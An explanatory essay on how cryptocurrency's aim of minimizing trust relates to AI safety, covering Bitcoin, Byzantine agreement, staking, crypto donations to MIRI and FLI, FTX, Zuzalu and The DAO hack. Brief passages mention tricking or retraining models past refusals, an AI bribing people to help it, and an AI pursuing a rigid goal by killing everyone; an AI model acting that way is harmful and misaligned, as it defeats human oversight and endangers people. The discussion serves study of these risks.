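# How the cryptocurrency community's aim of minimizing trust shapes its AI safety proposals

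## What it means to minimize trust

Trust minimization means designing a system so that its users depend as little as possible on the honesty of any particular person or institution. It is the central aim of cryptocurrency, which began with Bitcoin in 2009. Since the mid-2010s, some cryptocurrency developers have applied the same aim to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They have proposed cryptographic proofs of what a model computed, AI training spread across machines with different owners, deposits that an operator forfeits for misconduct, and limits on AI chips that no government could lift alone. The reasoning behind these proposals comes from earlier work on electronic commerce and payments.

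### Szabo's argument

In *The God Protocols*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1997) imagined an ideal intermediary, a deity on everybody's side. All parties send the deity their private inputs, and it returns the right answer and reveals nothing else. In practice, the intermediary is usually a company, such as a bank, and the other parties must rely on its honesty. Security engineers call it a trusted third party. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, Szabo (2001) argued that a designer who simply assumes such a party exists leaves a weakness in the design that somebody else will have to fix at great expense.

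His main example came from his own work on certificate authorities, the firms that vouch for the identity of websites. The inventors of web encryption had assumed that such an authority would exist. The encryption software cost users a few dollars, while Verisign, the leading authority, could charge several hundred for a certificate. Verisign also gained some influence over who could run a secure website.

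Szabo's argument is at least as much about cost as about dishonesty. Copying code costs little, whereas making an organization trustworthy requires staff, audits and legal liability. He wanted designers to estimate the cost of third parties first, then choose the cryptography that relies on them least, even if it is clumsier. Sometimes he would accept a security hole to avoid a third party. For example, SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, does without certificate authorities, so an eavesdropper could intercept the first connection. Szabo knew of no case where anyone had used that gap to spy on a user.

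He also took up other security researchers' suggestion to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which turns "The customers trust the exchange" into the warning "The customers are vulnerable to the exchange". But he granted that "trust" can also mean nearly the opposite, as when people trust armour because somebody has tested it well. He also drew from his own title the awkward conclusion that "all security protocols have security holes", because none is wholly free of trust assumptions.

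### Double spending and the honest majority

A digital coin is data, and data can be copied. Alice can sign the same coin over to Bob and then to Carol, and both signatures will be genuine. This is called double spending. The usual remedy is a bank or mint that sees every payment and decides which came first. In 2008 the pseudonymous Nakamoto proposed in *Bitcoin* that all payments be announced publicly and that the whole network agree on their order.

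In proof of work, computers called miners gather new payments into a block and search for a number to combine with it. They run the block and each number they try through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, until they get a fingerprint that starts with enough zeros. Miners can find the number only by trial and error, but anyone can check it with a single calculation. Each block includes the previous block's fingerprint, so anyone who wants to alter an old payment must redo the work for that block and every later one. Participants treat the chain with the most work as the true record. Whoever completes a block earns new coins.

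Suppose Alice pays Bob, waits for the goods, and secretly builds a rival chain on which the coin returns to her. Let *p* be the chance that an honest miner finds the next block and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance that Alice does. If she is *z* blocks behind, her chance of ever catching up is (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. Nakamoto added an allowance for the blocks she may already have built in secret, and worked out how long Bob should wait to keep her chance of success below 0.1%.

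| Alice's share of computing power | Blocks Bob must wait for | Time at ten minutes a block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | just under 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | about 57 hours |

If attackers control 50% of the computing power, no wait is long enough to make a payment safe from reversal. Users no longer have to trust a bank, but they do have to assume that no cooperating group of attackers controls as much computing power as the honest participants do. Even an attacker with a majority cannot create coins from nothing or spend other people's, because honest participants reject invalid payments, but the attacker can take back their own recent payments.

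### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists had studied agreement among unreliable machines long before Bitcoin. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, published by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in 1982, describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors and may send conflicting messages to different generals, as a faulty computer might. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. A system that reaches this kind of agreement even when some participants behave arbitrarily is called Byzantine fault tolerant.

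If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones can't be sure of acting together. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to obey and attack. But if the commander did send "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

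Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant lies, he is outvoted two to one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice, retreating if there is no majority.

In general, *n* participants can tolerate *f* faulty ones if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Four participants can tolerate one, and a hundred can tolerate at most 33. Ninety-nine cannot tolerate 33, because they could form three groups of 33 with all the faulty participants in one group, which is equivalent to the unsolvable case of three generals with one traitor.

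Lamport and colleagues proved this limit for unsigned messages. If the generals can sign their messages unforgeably, they can agree despite any number of traitors, as long as messages arrive and everyone can tell when one is missing. On the internet, a late message looks the same as a missing one, so the one-third limit applies even with signatures. If 33 of 100 participants may be faulty, a participant can wait for only 67 replies, because the other 33 may never come. Up to 33 of those 67 may be false, which leaves at least 34 honest replies, a majority by one.

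### What a majority costs

A guarantee that holds only if fewer than a third of participants fail requires a list of participants. Online, one person can pose as thousands, so Nakamoto counted computing power instead. The economist Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, thinks Nakamoto then made a conceptual error by keeping the same kind of guarantee. A company running its own database servers can sensibly ask how likely it is that a third of them will fail together. In a network that anyone can join anonymously, the relevant question is how much it would cost someone to buy a majority of the computing power, and what they could gain.

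He argues that miners keep joining until their total spending matches what mining pays, which in recent years has averaged about $250,000 a block. An attacker must at least match that spending for as long as the attack lasts, so the payments to honest miners must always stay large relative to what an attacker could gain. On these figures, an attacker able to rent the machines for an hour, or six blocks, would need roughly $1.5 million and would recover much of it in mining rewards. If the potential gain grows a thousandfold, so must the spending on mining. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, compared this to a bank that needs a thousand times as many guards when it holds a thousand times as much money. Ordinary banks avoid this problem because the same police and courts protect all of them.

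Budish argues that nobody has taken Bitcoin down because mining chips are useless for anything else, so an attack that wrecked Bitcoin would also wreck the attacker's investment. He estimates that this raises the cost of an attack by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. DSHR's Blog's *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), which mostly defends Bitcoin against such critics, quotes a 2024 estimate by Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady that a majority of mining power would cost about $6.77 billion. Farokhnia and Goharshady also warn that options and futures let people bet on a fall in Bitcoin's price, so an attacker with a large enough bet would want the collapse.

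### Programs, deposits and organizations

A blockchain is a record kept by many computers, which follow fixed rules to agree on its contents, with no central keeper. Bitcoin's blockchain records payments. Ethereum, which Vitalik Buterin and others launched in 2015, also runs smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by their own rules. A smart contract might hold a buyer's money and release it to the seller when both sign, or return it to the buyer if they haven't both signed within thirty days. Szabo coined the term in the 1990s. He hoped to make contracts hard to breach so that people would need courts less often, and wrote in *Smart Contracts* that this need "can be minimized, but not eliminated".

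Smart contracts make it possible to punish strangers. Participants post a deposit in order to take part (staking) and lose it if they are caught breaking the rules (slashing). Ethereum has relied on deposits instead of proof of work since 2022. Cryptoeconomics is the design of such protocols, which combine cryptography with rewards and penalties so that honest behaviour is profitable. *Cryptoeconomics for beginners and experts alike* describes an early account of the field that the Ethereum researcher Vlad Zamfir gave at a 2015 workshop. Zamfir pointed out that cryptography works on information that already exists, while incentives affect what people will do next.

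A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an organization that uses smart contracts to manage its funds and votes. Members typically hold tokens and vote on proposals, and the contracts pay out if a proposal passes. The contracts also pay out when a mistake in their code allows it, as happened in 2016 at a DAO called The DAO.

### Where the trust goes

Buterin (2015), in *Visions, Part 2*, said that nothing is absolutely "trustless", the term enthusiasts often use for these systems. He defined trust as a model of how some person or group will behave, together with a willingness to act on that model. For any system that humans maintain, some combination of motives would lead them to collude against its users. A designer can widen the range of motives people may have while keeping the chance of failure low. "Minimizing trust" can hardly be defined more exactly than this, and the definition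 implies that users must always rely on other people to some degree.

Someone who moves their savings from a bank to Bitcoin no longer depends on the honesty of the bank's managers. They now need the mathematics behind digital signatures to be sound, the software to be free of serious errors, the hardware to work correctly, and hostile parties to control less than half of the computing power. Each of these depends on people. Buterin asked readers to choose between 31 well-vetted banks in different countries, legally accountable if they collude, and an unknown number of mining firms, 90% of whose chips might come from Taiwan or Shenzhen. He expected most people to pick the banks for mainstream securities trading.

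Systems that rely on a majority also differ in how much trust they require. In a comment on the workshop report, Buterin distinguished three kinds: those that need 51% of participants to be altruistic, those that need 51% not to collude, and those where the colluders would also have to destroy much of their own money. The last kind is the easiest to rely on.

Trusting code and a majority instead of one manager can still be a good exchange, because outsiders can inspect code and a majority is harder to bribe. Buterin's case rested more on access than on safety. He thought large institutions in rich countries were mostly trustworthy enough already, but that their reputations had taken centuries and enormous sums to build. A few unknown programmers in Nigeria have no such reputation, but they can put their customers' money under the control of a program that gives them no power to steal it.

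In practice, many users still trust a company. Budish cites a finding that about 75% of Bitcoin transaction volume since 2015 has involved exchanges or similar businesses, which are traditional trusted third parties. Szabo has kept to his corollary, writing in a November 2025 post reported by Bitcoinist that real cryptocurrencies are "trust-minimized" and that each has a "legal attack surface", meaning that people can attack it through the law as well as through its code.

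### Alignment and the people who work on it

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Because no one has a general solution, mainstream AI safety relies on several partial tools. Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behavior. Company safety policies set out in advance which safeguards the company will apply if a model has a given ability. Outside testers check some of the companies' claims, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act impose duties on developers. The field includes alignment researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits, independent evaluators such as METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and legislators. They disagree among themselves, most sharply over whether the leading companies should be building such systems at this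 pace.

All of these tools depend on somebody doing a job honestly and well. *Trust in blockchain-based systems* (Becker and Bodó, 2021) distinguishes trust between persons from trust in institutions, and people working on mainstream AI safety mostly try to earn the second kind. A cryptocurrency developer is likely to see the same arrangement as a set of trusted third parties.

Simply replacing them is difficult because nobody knows how to write "this model is not deceiving its users" as a rule that any computer can check, like "nobody may spend a coin twice." *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, makes a related point about training: a permanent record helps auditors but cannot by itself stop a participant from slipping in poisoned data. Decentralization may even weaken security, according to the survey, since some participants will protect their machines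 badly. Some of the survey's contributors work for FLock.io, one of the projects it covers, so these criticisms do not come from opponents of the field.

### Who is in the cryptocurrency community

People in the cryptocurrency community want quite different things. Ethereum's researchers are the most committed to trust minimization as a principle. In March, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that funds much of their work, published a mandate that sets a "walkaway test", under which Ethereum should keep working if the foundation and today's core developers disappeared. The foundation says it would rather work with people in other fields who share its principles than with people in crypto who do not, and that a billion users in a centralized silo would count as failure.

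Token projects sell a service and issue a tradable coin. Lui and colleagues list more than two dozen in AI alone, including Vana for data, Gensyn for computing power and Bittensor for training, and nearly all of them use staking. Whatever their founders believe, these projects gain when their coins rise in value, so there is reason to read their safety claims with some care.

Investors are less closely tied to the principle of minimizing trust. Cryptonews' *Ethereum Leaders Launch ‘Trustless Manifesto’ to Protect Crypto Decentralization* reports an Ethereum developer's complaint about the venture firm Paradigm. Its co-founder Matt Huang also runs Tempo, a competing blockchain that raised $500 million from backers including Stripe and Sequoia. The developer feared that corporate incentives would displace the community's long-term aims, and said that Paradigm had turned heavily toward AI after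 losing its investment in the exchange FTX. Policy groups in Washington, such as Coin Center and the Blockchain Association, make the case for cryptocurrency to legislators and regulators, so they regularly work with the institutions that it was designed to bypass.

This split has long existed even among developers. In the same 2015 comment, Buterin divided projects into "pure cryptoeconomic" ones, which try to do without any existing network of social trust, and "hybrid" ones, which build on such networks. He added that people can believe pure systems deserve to exist without believing they should be society's main infrastructure.

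## How people, money and ideas passed from cryptocurrency to AI safety

In the 1990s, several people who later shaped digital cash and several who later shaped AI safety wrote to the same mailing lists. From 2017 on, people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety groups. The two communities began holding events together in 2023, but far less has passed from cryptocurrency to AI safety in ideas than in money.

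### The mailing lists

The extropians, a loose group of technological optimists centred on California, hoped that science would end ageing and let people settle space. They started an email list in 1991, and the cypherpunks started theirs a year later. The cypherpunks wanted to protect privacy by writing encryption software and giving it away, which they thought more dependable than asking governments for privacy. A good number of people subscribed to both lists.

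One subscriber was Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the email encryption program PGP. He explained electronic cash to readers of the extropians' magazine in 1993, and in January 2009 he received the first Bitcoin payment, from Nakamoto. Szabo and Wei Dai also subscribed. Dai wrote cryptographic software, and his 1998 proposal for a currency called b-money is the first reference in Nakamoto's paper. On the extropian list they met Robin Hanson, an economist who wanted to settle disputes over facts with betting markets, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

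Finney and Dai later wrote for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. Dai used the forum to post the idea now known as updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent whose choices others can predict should pick the policy that would have looked best in advance and stick to it whatever it learns later. MIRI's researchers worked on the idea for years. This is probably the clearest case of AI safety adopting an idea from a pioneer of digital cash, although the idea is unrelated to money or blockchains.

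The cypherpunks' suspicion of central control did not carry over to MIRI, which for much of its early history hoped that one small, careful team would build the first very powerful AI. Everyone else would have had to trust that team, which is close to the opposite of minimizing trust.

### The first donors

The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose steeply in 2017, and some early buyers gave part of their gains to MIRI. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Three are anonymous Ethereum investors. The others include Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems. Tallinn has published more about his giving than any of the other donors on the list.

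Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, co-founded two organizations that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* (Müür, 2021), he named the AI company DeepMind as the most prominent of his biggest successes, but added that "the most ridiculous investments tend to be in crypto space".

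He sometimes gave cryptocurrency directly, which could complicate the recipient's accounting. Fortune (2020) reported that when the British AI company Faculty accepted cryptocurrency from him for work on AI safety, its accountants had to find someone else who knew how to record it. Faculty eventually listed the coins as an intangible asset, which meant it would have to book a loss if their value fell but could not book a gain if it rose.

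*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed Tallinn to five years of giving, with each year's minimum set at 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. A crash therefore lowered the minimum at once, but a boom raised it only if the price stayed high all year. The figures here come from three of his yearly reports, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

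| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | Grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Some of this money went to other causes, such as research on ageing, but AI safety groups depended on it heavily. One commenter on the 2024 report thanked Tallinn for helping the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, get started. Cryptocurrency gave Tallinn more to spend, but it is harder to find any influence on what he funded. He had already chosen the cause and co-founded both of his organizations before the 2017 boom, and he wrote that he found his collaborators in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford because almost everyone who knew about AI safety was there.

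### The gifts of May 2021

Cryptocurrency prices peaked again in the spring of 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that Buterin gave the institute 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, on 12 May. He had already given more than $1 million, including a large gift in 2017. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had made a larger donation of 3,001 voting tokens in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a coin with a stable price. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The investor required MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of the money a year until 2024 and keep the rest for 2025.

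Buterin's gift to FLI was much larger and came from his holdings of Shiba Inu, a joke currency in the style of Dogecoin. Most public information about the gift comes from his March 2026 post on X, which CoinDesk reported in an article reposted as BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*. The currency's creators had sent him a huge quantity of tokens without asking, so that they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the price to collapse and hurried to get rid of them. He phoned his stepmother in Canada, had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and added it to another 78-digit number from his backpack. Presumably the sum was the key to the tokens, and a thief would have needed both numbers.

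He sold what he could and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. He divided the remaining tokens equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund. He thought FLI would get $10 million to $25 million for its half before the price collapsed, because so few people were buying Shiba Inu, but it got roughly $500 million.

That figure comes from Buterin. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts the gift at $665.8 million. Part of the gap may be the difference between the tokens' value when the institute received them and what buyers eventually paid. The institute's finances page describes the gift as "major" and "unconditional" but gives no amount. The article's headline overstates how much went to AI policy, since CryptoRelief received half of the tokens.

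People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, wondered how much credit they could take for Buterin's donations. A commenter on IanDavidMoss's post *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M (in ETH) to GiveWell* suggested that a member of the movement who had been in touch with Buterin might have influenced his giving. That may be so, though Buterin had been giving to MIRI since at least 2017. EA Forum's *Vitalik Buterin* page includes the announcement of FLI's Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety, a new programme to support young researchers.

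### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, was a committed effective altruist and said he meant to give away nearly all his money. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. The fund earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. Cornell University received $1.5 million, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, received $1.25 million. FTX's executives also invested $500 million in Anthropic, then a young AI company focused on safety.

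In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them, because it had passed their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Groups that had planned their year around promised grants lost them, and those that had already received money had to consider whether it belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center decided that its grant morally belonged to them and said it would return the money. FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to repay creditors.

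FTX did little to minimize trust, although it is sometimes cited as the point at which cryptocurrency's values reached AI safety. It was an ordinary company holding other people's money, the kind of third party Szabo had warned about, and no smart contract stopped its managers from taking the deposits. The Future Fund's grants also depended on the judgement of a small staff and the advisers they picked. Any lesson about trust that AI safety groups drew from the affair concerned their donors.

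### Bankless and Zuzalu

Three months later, in February 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on *Bankless*, a podcast for Ethereum enthusiasts. He told the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, that he expected advanced AI to kill everyone and saw little hope of preventing it. The hosts were visibly shaken. They later invited Hanson, who thinks this outcome unlikely, and Christiano, whose estimate of the danger falls between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. A large cryptocurrency audience heard the case for AI risk at length, many of them probably for the first time. In this exchange, ideas passed from AI safety to cryptocurrency, and no one on the programme proposed using a blockchain to solve alignment.

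Zuzalu, a two-month residential gathering in Montenegro that Buterin initiated, devoted 7 May 2023 to cryptocurrency and alignment. Flashbots, a research group that studies how traders profit from controlling the order of transactions on Ethereum, recorded the day's programme in *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023). The document opens with a line from a 2016 essay in which Buterin urged researchers in the two fields to listen to each other more.

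The speakers from cryptocurrency made proposals. Phil Daian of Flashbots suggested using cryptocurrency markets to test theories about how unaligned agents behave, because trading bots there compete over transaction order, each pursuing its own profit, and nobody controls the result. This has some appeal because the bots are real and trade with real money. But they have a single, known goal, whereas much of the difficulty of alignment is not knowing what goal a trained model has.

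Xinyuan Sun spoke about commitments. If an agent can lock its future action into a smart contract, other agents can rely on that action without trusting the agent, so parties that would otherwise betray each other may cooperate. In his abstract, Sun said he would also cover the limits of these commitments, and he described the harm they already cause in cryptocurrency markets as the same problem that cooperative AI researchers face.

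Barry Whitehat wanted to stop an AI from bribing people to help it. Bribers normally pay only if they can verify that the other person did as agreed. Cryptographers have designed voting systems in which voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to, so buying a vote is pointless. Whitehat proposed combining such a system with proof that each participant is a distinct human who controls their own key. This would protect votes and other actions inside the system, but would do little to stop an AI from paying an employee to copy a file, since the AI can check that the file has arrived.

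The most practical idea was Daniel Kang's proposal to use zero-knowledge proofs to audit AI systems. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that reveals only that a statement is true. A company could use one to prove that it had run a particular model without publishing the model. Kang worked through the example of Twitter's algorithm for ranking posts and said the same method would work on providers such as OpenAI.

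Alignment researchers were well represented at Zuzalu. Nate Soares of MIRI joined a conversation about separating alignment from ethics, and Jessica Taylor surveyed fifteen years of alignment research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described what he had learned during a year's leave at OpenAI. Deger Turan presented Open Agency Architecture, a plan to let powerful AI systems produce only weaker outputs that people can verify. None of their abstracts proposes using a blockchain. Buterin spoke about good and bad futures with AI, and his abstract doesn't propose a cryptographic remedy. Zuzalu therefore counts as a discussion between the two groups, in which the cryptocurrency researchers made most of the proposals.

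In November 2024, Ethereum's main developer conference in Bangkok included a one-day summit on d/acc, Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. Its subjects ranged from decentralized AI to defences against disease. According to Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), the last session was a half-hour conversation between Buterin, the economist Eli Dourado and Robin Hanson. Hanson had been a regular on the extropian list, which began more than thirty years before the summit. Because this was Buterin's own event, it is poor evidence that anyone in mainstream AI safety had taken up his programme.

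### How large the cryptocurrency share was

By 2025 this funding had become a political issue. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on AI risk to a small circle. Fortune (2025) names four of its members: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. The last three made some or all of their wealth in cryptocurrency. But the largest funder by far was Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Facebook.

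Cryptocurrency was also an unsteady source of money. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, held in December 2025, raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. MIRI noted in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it tends to receive large sums from cryptocurrency donors in boom years, and that the market had been down for much of that quarter. Even so, $1.6 million of the total was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. In January an anonymous donor, probably the Ethereum investor whom MIRI now lists among its largest donors for 2026, added $2.9 million. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, about twice as much as the matching grant and the January donation combined.

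### What Buterin's gift paid for

Little of the Shiba Inu money appears on FLI's balance sheet. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* put its total assets at $11.8 million at the end of 2022 and $1.8 million a year later. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 report that a related nonprofit, the Lightcone Foundation, gave it $45.2 million that year, nearly all of its income. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. FLI's *Finances* page attributes the money to "our funds functioning as an endowment" and says that Buterin's gift serves partly as an endowment. The most likely reading is that the Lightcone Foundation holds what remains of the gift, though the accounts never mention Buterin. Anyone can look up the original transfer on Ethereum's public record, but after that outsiders have to rely on audited accounts, as with any other charity.

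In March 2026 Buterin said publicly that he was uncomfortable with how FLI was using the money. When he donated, FLI had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work on peace and public reasoning. He said it had since made cultural and political action its main method. By his account, FLI did this because it believed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) was coming fast, and that somebody had to counter the large AI companies' lobbying budgets.

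MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Buterin's warning about "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools", which he expected to provoke backlashes and produce fragile or authoritarian solutions. He said FLI's work on biological weapons relied mainly on making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. But users can trick a model into complying, or retrain an open one until it does. Once such safeguards fail, he argued, the natural next step is to ban open models, and then to help one trusted company stay ahead of everyone else. He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, even though these agencies are a source of the danger, for example through leaks from government laboratories.

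Spending by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) fits his description only loosely. It rose from $17 million in 2024, according to an earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page, to $46.2 million in 2025. Spending on media and outreach rose from about $1.9 million to $5.8 million, but its share of the total rose only from 11% to just under 13%. More than half of the 2025 spending was grants to other charities, and the totals do not separate grants for campaigning from grants for research. Buterin also praised some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on keeping AI "pro-human" that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and its research on preventing AI from concentrating power.

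He could complain but not do much else. FLI calls him its "largest donor by far" and says that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. (Tallinn does have one, as one of its five directors.) For FLI this is a strength, because a charity that answers to its donors can hardly claim to be independent. Still, it is striking that Buterin, who comes from a community that aims to minimize trust, gave away half a billion dollars on the basis of a plan that FLI was free to change. MIRI's anonymous investor had at least set a yearly spending limit. Buterin may have thought conditions weren't worth the trouble for a gift he expected to be worth $25 million at most. He has since directed about $40 million of his own money towards d/acc, the idea he most wanted funded, with a large part going to secure hardware. That is less than a tenth of what FLI received from his windfall.

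### The debate with Verdon

In the spring of 2026 Buterin was also arguing with people who thought him far too cautious. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, helped start effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and distrusts attempts to steer it. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted a debate between him and Buterin on its cryptocurrency podcast and reposted it on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin, who works for the firm, moderated. The two men discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source and decentralization affect who benefits from it.

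Both men fear concentrated power and favour open technology, so the debate was partly a disagreement between like-minded people. Hostility to central control can lead people to take an interest in AI safety, but it can just as well lead them to oppose every rule on AI, on the ground that somebody would have to enforce it.

In electoral politics, cryptocurrency money has more often appeared on the AI industry's side. The journalist Molly White, who tracks campaign spending, found that both industries had spent money in 15 races in 2026, a total of $26.5 million. The most common pairing was Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency campaign group, and Leading the Future, an AI group that opposes strict regulation. The two groups share operatives. Fairshake picks candidates for their views on cryptocurrency, so its spending may not reflect a view on AI, though candidates who benefit from both groups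 have little reason to care why each one supports them.

Buterin has continued to argue with AI safety advocates. In an essay answering the blogger Scott Alexander, he objected to making safety depend on one laboratory's lead, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported in December.

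## Deposits, penalties and markets as checks on AI

In an essay of 4 July 2016, after early comments from Tallinn, Buterin set out what people who design cryptocurrency protocols and people who study the risks of advanced AI could learn from each other. He argued that they share a basic problem, which is how to use a simple, rigid system to govern a complex, clever one whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

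Developers write down a rigid goal for an AI, and an extremely capable AI might pursue it in ways they didn't intend. If the goal were to cure cancer, the AI might find that the most reliable method is to kill everyone. If its developers ruled out killing, it might freeze everyone instead. A cryptocurrency's protocol is also rigid, and clever people look for ways to profit from it. Buterin saw mainly a difference of scale between the two problems. He compared AI safety researchers to people with an IQ of 150 trying to control something with an IQ of 6,000, and a protocol to something with an IQ of 5 trying to control people with an IQ of 150.

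He described several techniques that cryptocurrency developers were trying. One was to delay every important action. Another was to appoint curators with enough power to stop an attack but too little to carry out a serious one, which he compared to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Developers could also prove mathematically that a program will never take a certain action in less than seven days. He thought nobody could prove in general that a system is honest, because human values are too complex to write down, but that narrow proofs might rule out some simple bugs in an AI's goal. In return, AI safety researchers could offer their theories of how agents cooperate when they can read each other's source code, as a DAO's members and rivals can.

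The comparison makes the AI problem look easier than it is. A protocol leaves its users only a few possible moves. Kleros, a blockchain-based court that pays jurors to settle disputes, describes cryptoeconomics as economics in which cryptography defines the available actions. You can choose whether to sign a message, but you can't forge someone else's signature. Nobody can list every action available to an AI agent with a web browser. Protocol designers can also assume that most attackers want money, whereas alignment researchers often don't know what a model's goals are.

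### The DAO

When the essay appeared, Ethereum's developers were dealing with an example of its argument. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. Members who wanted to leave could call a function named "split", which moved their share of the fund's ether into a new fund, called a child DAO. The contract sent the ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker called the function, then called it again before the first call had finished. Buterin told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker was collecting ether many times over in a single transaction.

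The attacker took 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund and worth about $53 million, according to the security company WithSecure (2016). Five days earlier, one of the fund's creators had acknowledged a bug of this kind in similar software but said The DAO was not at risk. The contract ran exactly as written, and the fund's terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, so the attacker could claim to have broken no rule.

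The money could still be recovered, because the code held it in the child DAO for at least 27 days. Bitcoin Magazine (2016) quoted Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, who had called DAOs an experiment in "governance by code rather than law or norms" and was glad the delay gave people time to decide what to do. Friendly hackers meanwhile used the same bug to move the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze the stolen funds, but the security blog Hacking Distributed (2016) pointed out that their fix would let anyone flood the network with computations at no cost.

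That left changing the ledger itself, which Fortune (2016) called "the nuclear option". The Ethereum Foundation (2016) used an online poll to set the default in Geth, the main Ethereum software. Votes were weighted by ether, so people who held more had more say. The change took effect on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which members could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners adopted it. Some users refused and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin committed the foundation to the new version but accepted that others could run their own.

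The law professor Eric Posner, in *The cryptocurrency (and more broadly, blockchain) governance conundrum*, traces the enthusiasm for blockchains to an old dream of governance without human discretion. But the DAO's members got their money back only because people used their discretion. Szilágyi (2016), one of Ethereum's lead developers, admitted in *DAO Wars* that smart contracts took far more effort to write than the developers had expected, and that agreeing on a response took a surprising amount of debate.

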